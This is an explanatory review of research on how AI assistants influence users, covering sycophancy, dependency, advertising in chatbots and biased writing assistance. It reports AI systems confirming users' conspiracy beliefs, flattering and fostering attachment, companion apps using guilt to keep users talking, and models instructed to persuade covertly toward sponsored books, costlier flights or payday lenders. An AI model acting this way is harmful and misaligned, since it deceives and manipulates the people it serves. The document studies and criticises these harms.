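| Reality | Claude confirms or invents something that could leave the user with false beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user lets Claude decide what is right or who is a good person | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Action | The user lets Claude make or script decisions that depend on personal values | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

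The last two columns can't be combined into a success rate, because the researchers looked for actual distortion in conversations with moderate as well as severe potential for it. The search probably misses most actual distortion, because someone who follows bad advice and regrets it a month later rarely goes back to tell the chatbot.

In the severe cases of the first kind, Claude told users that coincidences at work or on social media proved a conspiracy against them, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". Claude usually validated beliefs that users supplied and rarely invented its own, and in most of these conversations the belief grew. Cases of the second kind often concerned partners, whom Claude called "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side. In the third, people asked what to text someone they were dating, and Claude sometimes also told them how many hours to wait. They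 sent Claude's wording unchanged, and some later wrote that "it wasn't me".

Those users had handed over their judgement rather than been persuaded by an argument. Asking for a draft is usually harmless, and Sharma and colleagues accept that people may sensibly defer to others. The test is whether the result still matches the person's own values. Someone who dislikes confrontation but sends an ultimatum because Claude wrote one has acted against her values, even if her beliefs and values haven't changed.

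Severe cases are rare, but the potential for distortion varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health. The share was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. A company with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality, if its model and users resembled Claude and its users. These figures are rough, because the scale has only four steps and the classifier could usually match a human's rating only to within one step.

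The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before June, but the rise took months, so the releases alone don't seem to explain it. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or they may have complained less about code as the models made fewer basic mistakes, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the rise, though, because the rate also rose within those topics.

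Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with distortion potential more often than to others. Where there were signs of actual harm, people who had adopted a false belief still rated the conversation above average, but those who had acted or judged against their own values rated it well below average. This makes sense if people can notice that a message didn't sound like them but can't notice that a belief is false. Thumbs-down ratings might therefore help identify some surrendered decisions, but they will miss delusions.

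Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used 360 prompts written to tempt a model into taking over someone's judgement. Choosing the replies that the reward model scored highest neither increased nor reduced such behaviour much, but this was better than choosing by raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have been.

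### Weeks of conversation

Most of this evidence comes from single conversations, but people return to assistants for months. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They controlled its warmth with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it writes. Adding the pattern made the chatbot joke, claim feelings and show interest in the user, while subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

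| Measure | Warm minus cold | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging people found it | +7.4 | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for both, faster for warm |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell for both, faster for warm |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | Steady |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured before and after |
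| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 | Measured at the end |

The last two rows show changes in what people wanted and believed, though nobody had argued for either change. In a parallel study of 1,506 people who each had only one conversation, warmth had no detectable effect on these two measures a month later.

As the weeks passed, people enjoyed the warm chatbot less and minded losing it more. Kirk and colleagues interpret this pattern using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. About 23% of participants individually showed both changes. The researchers estimate that one more person would show both for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional rather than political.

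The researchers call this combination "dependency", which is too strong a word for what they measured. Much of the extra sadness appeared in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose access, and people are often sad when something ends. The warmest version was also less appealing than a moderately warm one. This offers limited reassurance, because the researchers estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to the most appealing level of warmth.

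Four weeks of talking to a warm chatbot had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. People felt slightly better straight after the conversations, but this effect faded. Those assigned to emotional conversations ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those assigned to political ones. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that talking about politics helped a little and talking about feelings did not, but those people were in a separate study, and the researchers did not assign participants to the two studies at random.

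Ibrahim and colleagues tested agreement rather than warmth. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. The chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks on topics chosen to make flattery risky, such as dropping a friend or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic version became almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

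They spent as much time with other people as before, but that time felt different. The researchers suggest that people were comparing their friends unfavourably with the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, while in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points. The statistics fit this explanation but can't prove it, and a difference of 0.19 points is small. The chatbot had no memory between sessions, so a product that remembers its users could have a larger effect.

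Google DeepMind has tested whether tailoring a chatbot to the user makes the effect larger. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five consecutive days talking to a chatbot about their relationships. One group's chatbot had access to the earlier conversations, the second group's had a profile from a long questionnaire, and the third group's had neither. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, saw it as more competent and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation made no detectable difference to closeness. At first it made people less willing to follow advice, perhaps because they found it unsettling that an unfamiliar chatbot had information about their history.

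The rate at which people disclosed personal details grew faster with the chatbot that had a memory, but they did not describe those conversations as more intimate. In a separate task, they accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, though no more of its impossible ones. People in the memory and no-information groups ended the week less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The questionnaire group did not, and the researchers can only guess why.

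Akbulut and colleagues' main conclusion was that exposure mattered more than personalisation, but they randomised only personalisation and not exposure. Every participant used a chatbot, so some answers might have changed anyway after five days of thinking about relationships and filling in the same survey. Kirk and colleagues did vary exposure, though not by random assignment, and also found that memory had little effect on attachment or health. Together the two studies make it unlikely that a profile by itself creates a bond within a few weeks, but they provide little evidence about a companion that someone has used for two years.

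People choose these qualities when they can. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one to continue with. The reason that most distinguished them from the other participants was that it understood them best, but they were no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful. In *PRISM-X*, a study of 530 people from 52 countries by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), participants preferred models trained on human preferences to a standard one. That training had made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship.

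### Companions and the response to them

A companion app has a commercial reason to encourage attachment, since a subscriber who feels attached is less likely to cancel. When a user types that she is going to bed, for example, the companion could wish her good night or tell her that it will be lonely. The second reply works through guilt and gives her no false fact to check. That makes it manipulation in the sense used by El-Sayed and colleagues, even if she stays only five minutes longer. Moore and colleagues cite research that found companion apps using emotionally manipulative tactics when people tried to end a conversation.

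Sadness at parting is weaker evidence of wrongdoing, because a person can grow fond of a chatbot that has never tried to keep them using it. At the end of the month-long British study, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their chatbot, even though this took a little extra time. The odds were about twice as high as among people who had talked to it once. Some of these participants were just being polite.

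Legal pressure has come mostly after deaths and breakdowns. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included addiction, delusions and suicide. The next month, 42 state attorneys general in the United States wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Character.AI, a large companion service, announced that it would end open-ended roleplay for users under 18. Moore and colleagues want a broader rule that would stop general-purpose chatbots from claiming to be sentient or expressing romantic or platonic interest in users.

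Such rules would miss most of the people they are meant to protect if they covered only companion apps. A third of the British participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the year before the study. Of these, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship.

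## Advertising inside conversations

In February 2026, OpenAI began selling advertising space under ChatGPT's replies, so someone who asks for a bread recipe may now see an advertisement below the answer. Around the same time, researchers found that a chatbot instructed to promote sponsored products can change what most shoppers choose. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's answers contain no such promotion, so this finding may not apply to the advertisements below them.

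Suppose the cook's conversation turns to stand mixers. A labelled advertisement for one can appear beside the answer without changing the answer. Or the assistant can list several mixers, describe them all neutrally, and put the one whose maker paid at the top. Both are sponsored placements. The assistant can also argue for the sponsor by praising its mixer, mentioning the cook's sore wrists and finding small faults in the others. The cook then cannot tell which sentences the sponsor paid for.

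### What OpenAI sells

OpenAI first showed ads to logged-in adults in the United States on the free plan or Go, a low-cost plan. People on more expensive plans see none, and free users can switch ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. By 21 October, OpenAI counted more than 100,000 advertisers that had run campaigns, and ads were available in 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 20,000 advertisers in late August, so most advertisers probably joined within two months.

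The standard ad is a small card below the answer, with a headline, a description, a picture and a link. Advertisers write hints about the kinds of conversation that suit their product, rather than buying keywords, and software matches ads to conversations. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes two ways to do this. In one, the system turns the conversation into search queries and into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then looks for ads that closely match them. In the other, a language model interprets the conversation and suggests ads. Osmundson reports that a custom language model also runs the auction.

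OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* calls this a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". It does not give the weights, but the textbook version weights each bid by the chance that the user will click. In this invented example, two mixer makers want the space under the bread recipe.

| Seller | Highest bid per click | Chance of a click | Bid × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4 | 2% | 8 cents |
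| B | $3 | 3% | 9 cents |

B wins despite its lower bid. It pays $2.67 per click, just enough to match A's 8 cents, so OpenAI earns an average of 8 cents each time it shows the ad. Advertisers can also pay per view, or ask the system to aim for a later action such as a purchase.

In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises to label ads clearly, keep them visually separate from answers and never let them influence those answers. Advertisers receive total views and clicks but no conversations. Southern's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reports that advertisers also cannot see the queries OpenAI's system writes to match their ads, and that OpenAI has no plans to report which prompts triggered them. Withholding this information protects users' privacy, but it also prevents advertisers from checking why their ads appeared in a particular conversation.

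OpenAI does not show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who its software predicts are under 18. It also shows none near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. These rules limit where ads appear more clearly than they limit what information is used to choose them. When personalisation is on, the system can also use past chats and memories. If a woman tells ChatGPT in March that she shops when she is lonely, she should see no ad in that conversation if the filter works. But OpenAI's help page mentions only "select signals" from her wider use, so she cannot tell whether what she wrote in March affects the ad she sees under a recipe in June.

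ChatGPT's ad formats are changing quickly. In October, OpenAI introduced a visual ad that appears while ChatGPT generates an image (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) describes it as advertising in the processing time between prompts. In November, OpenAI signed deals with two advertising technology companies to fill unused ad space in ChatGPT (The Information, *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*).

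Other companies have made different choices. As of January 2026, Google had put ads in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, but not in its Gemini chatbot (Fortune, 2026). *LLM Ads Explained*, an August 2026 guide for marketers, reports that Microsoft shows ads in its Copilot assistant and that the AI search company Perplexity has stopped showing them. Anthropic shows no ads and presents this as a reason to trust it, according to Search Engine World's *OpenAI Starts Showing Ads in ChatGPT, a New Frontier for Paid Search*. The same article quotes a 1998 paper by Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, which warned that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". Google now earns about $265 billion a year from advertising, which suggests that a company's early position on ads is a weak guide to its later one.

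### An experiment with sponsored books

The best evidence on how advertising in a conversation affects shoppers comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026). They asked 2,012 regular ebook readers in the United States to choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. For each participant, the software randomly marked a fifth of the books displayed as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

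One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top of each page of results. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and showed books in a row that people could swipe through. For the placement group, the chatbot put the sponsored book first and described every book neutrally. For the other three groups, the researchers told it to persuade people to take the sponsored books. In one of these groups, it was also told to hide what it was doing. Another group got a warning in advance and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.

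| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If people chose at random, 20% would pick a sponsored book. Relative to that baseline, active persuasion led about half of the other 80% to pick one. The five models did not differ significantly.

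The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, as most people did. In the group that faced open persuasion without labels, only 22.3% reported any bias, but they were right about 80% of the books they named. Concealing the persuasion lowered the share who noticed bias to 14.6%. It also reduced the sponsors' sales by a third, because the models held back some of their most effective techniques.

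The models nearly always praised the sponsored books. They wrote an average of 67 more words about sponsored books than about the others, and used superlatives and emotional language for them far more often. But the amount of praise did not predict who chose a sponsored book. The strongest predictor was adding caveats and warnings about the other books, followed by describing those books flatly and tailoring the pitch for the sponsored book to the reader. These are correlations, since the models chose their own tactics and may have tried harder with people who were already wavering. The models rarely made things up, so fact-checking would have caught little.

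ChatGPT's current ads most resemble the placement group. In that group, the chatbot's 4.4-point lead over the search page was not statistically significant, but with about 400 people in each group, the true difference could be as large as 10 points. The resemblance is loose because the books in the placement group had no labels and appeared inside the chatbot's recommendations, whereas ChatGPT puts a labelled card below an otherwise normal answer, a format none of the five groups tested. The label and separate position should make ChatGPT's ads less influential. But OpenAI also matches ads to what the user wants, while the researchers assigned sponsorship at random, so a real ad could attract more buyers.

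### From placement to persuasion

In this experiment, persuasion led people to buy more than twice as many sponsored books as placement did. A company that can get this effect by editing a system prompt has an incentive to do so.

A company that sells clicks may also gain from answers that favour no brand. In the auction for the bread recipe, the runner-up's score sets OpenAI's earnings at 8 cents. If the answer made the cook twice as likely to click on B's ad alone, B would pay half as much per click and OpenAI would still earn 8 cents. But if the answer made the cook more interested in mixers in general, both sellers' chances of a click would rise. If they rose by half, to 3% and 4.5%, OpenAI would earn 12 cents. The company therefore benefits from answers that leave people wanting to buy something, such as a recipe that calls for a mixer when ten minutes of kneading would do.

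Keeping the ad system separate from the system that writes answers does not remove this incentive. The incentive could still influence the model if OpenAI compared versions of ChatGPT by ad revenue, much as it reportedly used return visits to measure success. There is no public evidence that OpenAI does this. OpenAI says it optimises answers for helpfulness, and Search Engine Land reported that the company promised before the launch not to optimise for time spent or revenue at the expense of users' experience.

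For now, OpenAI has a good financial reason to keep that promise. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion in August, while the company's total revenue had reportedly reached an annual rate of $20 billion by January. If breaking the promise made users distrust the answers, OpenAI would risk far more revenue than it could gain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned that ads could erode trust.

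That calculation changes as advertising grows. According to the trade publication AdExchanger, OpenAI has reportedly told investors to expect $100 billion in advertising revenue within about four years, a hundred times the August rate. OpenAI already has 1.2 billion weekly users, so it cannot get there mainly by adding more. It would need to show many more ads, charge more for each or make each one work better. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that advertisers will settle for a labelled box when ChatGPT's appeal lies in its personal conversation. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, says instead that the company wants to judge its ads by whether they help people get things done. A purchase could easily count as getting something done, even if the buyer did not need the product.

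OpenAI is already testing ads in which a model speaks for a sponsor. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes "Sponsored Agents", which people can talk to after clicking an ad. The advertiser gives the agent instructions, product data and forms for collecting customers' details, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI tests a ChatGPT ad format where the click opens a conversation* (2026). OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chat, according to a Korean news report, *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026). The test covers only some advertisers in the United States.

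Someone who clicks has chosen to hear a sales pitch, as people do when they walk into a car showroom, so this is much less troubling than a hidden sponsor. The same Korean report mentions a less conspicuous feature, in which a model would fit an ad's text to what the user had just written. The ad would still be a labelled card, but fitting the pitch to the reader was one of the three techniques that predicted sales in the book experiment. In November, ChatGPT also began adding verified "Business Agents" to help people shop (Moore, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding verified 'Business Agents' to help you shop more effectively*).

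Competition may restrain companies, since a user who feels cheated can switch to an assistant without ads. But users have to notice first, and fewer than one in four did in the book experiment. Researchers could compare the answers ChatGPT gives on plans with and without ads, but a difference would be hard to interpret because the plans may also use different models or settings.

### Asking for the cheapest flight

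In *Ads in AI chatbots?* (2026), Wu and others gave 23 models a system prompt for a travel assistant whose website had sponsorship deals with certain airlines. Most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on ten open models and two from the original study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. In each trial, a simulated user wanted to fly to Mumbai and could take a sponsored flight for $1,200–1,500 or another on a similar schedule for $500–700. The researchers then added a short request to the user's message. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

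| Request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Asking for a table nearly eliminated the steering and worked better than changing the system prompt. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o to serve only the customer, it still recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time.

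The paper's title overstates the table's role. The most effective request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and the sponsored flight was always the more expensive one. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked almost as well, and no version asked for a table alone. The experiment shows that these models will follow a clear rule from the user even when the system prompt favours a sponsor. Someone choosing a novel or a therapist has no such rule to give. A table might still help them, because the model would have to describe every option in the same format, but the model could fill the cells with the same faint praise that sold books in the study by Salvi and colleagues.

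Maier and colleagues confirmed much of the original study. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimated a baseline rate of 69% from their statistical model, against 70% in the original. But for GPT-4o, the rate was 45%, against about 71% in the original, perhaps because OpenAI has since changed the model. The rates also depend on which AI model grades the replies. For the same replies from the ten open models, three graders put the share of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. The table request reduced that share to 2% or less under all three graders.

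With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the user's wealth affected how often the model made the sponsored recommendation far more than the website's commission did. A user with $500 got the sponsored recommendation in 10–15% of trials, compared with about 90% for a user with $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points. A system trying to maximise the website's income would probably have responded more to the commission. The model seems instead to have followed a vague instruction to favour sponsors, applying it when the user appeared able to pay.

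In another test, the system prompt told the assistant to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest, and the user described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues argue that asking for a comparison would not protect people in this position, because such users are in no state to shop around. That may be right, but the researchers tested these requests only on flights.

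The count of promotions may also be too high, because the software searched each reply for the lenders' names or phrases such as "payday loan" and would have counted a warning against such loans as promotion. The researchers read 30 replies and estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2%. That sample is too small for such a precise estimate, because even if it contained no warnings, the true share of warnings could be close to 10%. Even then, the models would have promoted the lenders in the great majority of trials. All twelve models are either small or old, so the experiment does not show how the strongest current assistants would respond.

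### What a label can do

ChatGPT's ads carry a label, like sponsored posts in a feed. In June, OpenAI changed the label from "Sponsored" to "Ad" and moved the label from the top left of the box to the right, according to the marketing article *ChatGPT Ads* (2026).

Labels did little to counter a model's arguments for sponsored products. In the book experiment, 55.5% of participants chose sponsored books when they saw a warning and labels, compared with 61.2% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin of error allows for a fall of about 12 points, but even that would leave nearly half of the participants choosing sponsored books. The comparison is also less reliable than one within a single experiment, because the researchers recruited the labelled group a few weeks after the unlabelled one.

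One reason is that only the sponsored books were labelled, while the tactics that best predicted a sale were caveats and flat descriptions of the other books. A reader who discounted everything the chatbot wrote about sponsored books would still come away thinking that the others were dull. In the labelled group, the models also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

The low detection score in that group, 35.1%, does not prove that people overlooked the labels, because someone who saw a label and thought the chatbot was being open might reasonably report no bias. But other evidence suggests that the labels left out something people cared about. After the task, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. The researchers then told them the experiment's purpose and which books were sponsored, and let them choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about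 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, including the one that saw labels throughout. It fell by 3.2 points in the chatbot placement group and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group.

Salvi and colleagues describe these drops as modest, but only about a third of participants had initially kept their book. If everyone who changed their mind in the unlabelled persuasion group had chosen a sponsored book, nearly a quarter of those who had kept one gave it up. Some may have done so to please the researchers or because they were annoyed at being deceived. Either way, explaining the deception afterwards is not a practical remedy, because shoppers seldom get an explanation and a second chance right after buying.

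A label therefore suits advertising that a company keeps separate from the answer, as OpenAI says it does. When a sponsor's interest shapes the answer itself, it would be more useful to disclose the instruction the model received, for example to recommend one company's books over all others. Even that might not be enough, since people in the experiments on political persuasion often knew that a chatbot would try to change their minds and were persuaded anyway. Salvi and colleagues suggest going beyond disclosure by separating recommendation from commercial aims, having independent auditors inspect system prompts, or restricting the techniques a shopping assistant may use.

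### Whether a changed purchase is a changed preference

A reader who leaves with a sponsored thriller instead of a history book has changed her choice. She may now like thrillers more. She may also believe, because of the chatbot's caveats, that the history book is dry. Or she may have had no strong preference between two unfamiliar books and taken the one with the longer description.

The offer of a dollar helps distinguish between these. If persuasion had made people want their books more, more of them should have kept their book instead of taking the dollar. The researchers predicted that chatbots would have this effect, but the share who kept their book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across the five groups, with no significant differences. People who had talked to a chatbot enjoyed the experience more than those who had used the search page, but they were no more confident that the book suited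 them and no more likely to expect to read it.

Persuaded readers kept their books as often as everyone else, which Salvi and colleagues interpret as "genuine conviction." But most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40, which suggests that few had a strong preference to begin with and that persuasion redirected a weak preference without strengthening it. Persuasion may have worked mainly by changing beliefs about the alternatives, although nobody asked participants what they thought of the books they had rejected.

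That is reassuring about ebooks, where a poor choice wastes a few dollars and an evening, but less so where a false belief alone can cause harm. A traveller who takes the sponsored flight to Mumbai still wants a cheap ticket but has overpaid by at least $500. A borrower can end up in debt to a payday lender without coming to prefer expensive loans.

The experiment also isolated people from other influences. Participants had one session with one chatbot, and the researchers asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. Hayek's defence of advertising relied on the influence of rival sellers and other consumers, which was missing here. In ordinary life, a friend's recommendation might undo the chatbot's, or months of shopping through the same assistant might turn small nudges into a habit. Researchers could test whether the effect lasts by inviting the same readers back after several months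 and offering them books with neutral descriptions. If readers whom the chatbot had steered towards thrillers kept choosing them, the chatbot would have changed their taste as well as one purchase.

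## Influence through writing help and shared defaults

Unlike the chatbot that promoted sponsored books in its own messages, a writing tool suggests words for the user's own text. When a student pauses halfway through a sentence about nuclear power, for example, the tool offers an ending that she can accept with one key press. Experiments have found that suggestions like these change what people write and, to a lesser extent, what they think afterwards.

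### Biased autocomplete

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, were the first to demonstrate this kind of influence on a public issue. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had an autocomplete tool that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with a hidden instruction to argue one side. People with the favourable tool were about twice as likely as those without help to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical tool were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

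Laziness explains only part of the tool's influence. Participants who finished quickly followed the tool most closely, but it also affected those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the tool.

In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose tool favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those without a tool. Both tools shifted opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations, less than half their effect on what people wrote. Even when the tool opposed their own view, only 30% of people said its suggestions were unbalanced.

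Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University later led two more experiments with some of the same researchers. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those with biased autocomplete ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. The autocomplete also had a stronger effect than showing people a list of the same arguments before they wrote, so new information can't be the whole explanation. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions, though people who reject every suggestion may differ from the rest to begin with.

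In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with the tool moved towards its position, while the others' views did not change. The researchers warned some people beforehand that the tool was biased and told others straight afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The experiments measured only short-term effects, and the tools had instructions to take a side, unlike ordinary autocomplete.

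### From recalling ideas to judging them

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied what happens while people write. They interviewed 19 people while replaying each person's writing session and analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

In standard theories of writing, a writer searches her memory for ideas and then puts them into words. Autocomplete interrupts that search by showing a suggestion when she pauses to think. She reads it and considers whether she agrees. If she has no objection, she often accepts it and adds an example from her own life. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one participant said. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Participants still felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, but they could not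 choose which ideas the tool offered.

The session records fit this account. People with the tool took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time reading suggestions. In the group with the critical tool, the topics of addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the finished text.

People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had roughly four times the odds of writing about it. The odds were 1.65 times as high when counting only the words people typed themselves. Both figures probably overstate the influence, because the tool continues whatever the writer has started, so someone already writing about addiction will see more suggestions about addiction. The difference between the favourable and critical groups is better evidence because the researchers assigned the tools at random.

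A suggestion can determine what a writer writes about even when they reject its wording. One participant disliked the tool's cheerful suggestions and argued against them, and so still wrote about the points in them. This may explain why people who accepted no suggestions still changed their opinions. Bhat and colleagues compare the effect to the way news organisations influence which issues the public thinks about.

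It is less clear why writing something changes a person's opinion of it. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may adjust their views to match what they wrote, infer their views from it, or find the tool's arguments easier to recall. If they infer their views from words the tool supplied, they change their minds without being given a reason, which is closer to manipulation than rational persuasion.

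### How readers see the writer

AI help also changes what other people think the writer believes. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version based on the person's numerical rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph. Participants could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time.

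About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 23.4 points more informative. They also made writers seem less angry, better educated and richer. The changes were about half as large when the model only rewrote a full paragraph.

Röttger and colleagues count every such difference as a distortion, which may be too strict. Someone who struggles to put her views into words may find that the AI version expresses them better, and about half of those who preferred the AI version gave that reason. But most writers said they did not want to appear more extreme. In a second study, warning writers that AI tends to have this effect made them no more likely to edit the text or to prefer their own version.

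Readers also acted on these impressions. In a game with real money, they entrusted writers who had used AI with an extra 1.56 pence out of 20. The AI versions also shifted readers' opinions 1.4 points further than the human ones. Both effects were largest where the AI had most changed the impression of the writer. People who never use an AI writing tool can still be influenced by one when they read a neighbour's letter or a colleague's email.

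### The same lean in a billion drafts

If a newspaper with 500,000 readers has a slight lean that changes the mind of one reader in 200, it changes 2,500 minds. The same lean in an assistant with 1.2 billion users would change six million. Readers also usually know a newspaper's politics, and a rival paper may lean the other way. Text written with the assistant's help appears under millions of different users' names, so the assistant's lean can look like a view that many people reached independently.

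Shared errors also don't cancel out as independent ones do. If 1,000 people estimate how many homes a city needs, and each is typically wrong by 10% in a random direction, their average will be off by about 10% / √1,000, or 0.3%. If an assistant pushes every estimate up by 2%, the average will be about 2% too high, and asking more people won't reduce that error.

Small shifts can matter in a close election. Naaman says in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to change the outcome. That is roughly half of Donald Trump's 2016 margin there, though he would have won the presidency without the state. A half-point shift in someone's view on an issue also does not necessarily change their vote.

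Ordinary models have biases that nobody requested. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, gave Indian and American participants autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, which had not been instructed to favour either culture. The most common suggestions included pizza for favourite food and Christmas for favourite festival. With the tool, the average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The Indian essays moved further towards ordinary American writing than the American essays did towards Indian writing.

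The statistical test treats nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as independent although only 118 people wrote them, so this evidence is less precise than it looks. Participants' writing also may not reflect their tastes, since an Indian participant who accepts the suggestion "pizza" to finish a paid task may still prefer biryani.

### Narrower writing and narrower ideas

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, reviews several other studies that found a similar narrowing within groups. Padmakumar and He found that people's essays became less varied when they wrote with a model trained to follow instructions. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from AI improved individual stories but made them more alike. Each writer sees only the improvement in her own story, so she would not notice the loss of variety across the group.

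People who use similar wording may still think differently. Sourati and others analyzed 880,000 texts and found that style converged but the core content stayed the same. Ideas seem to narrow mainly when the AI supplies them. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote metaphors with AI help. The group's metaphors remained varied when people came up with the ideas themselves.

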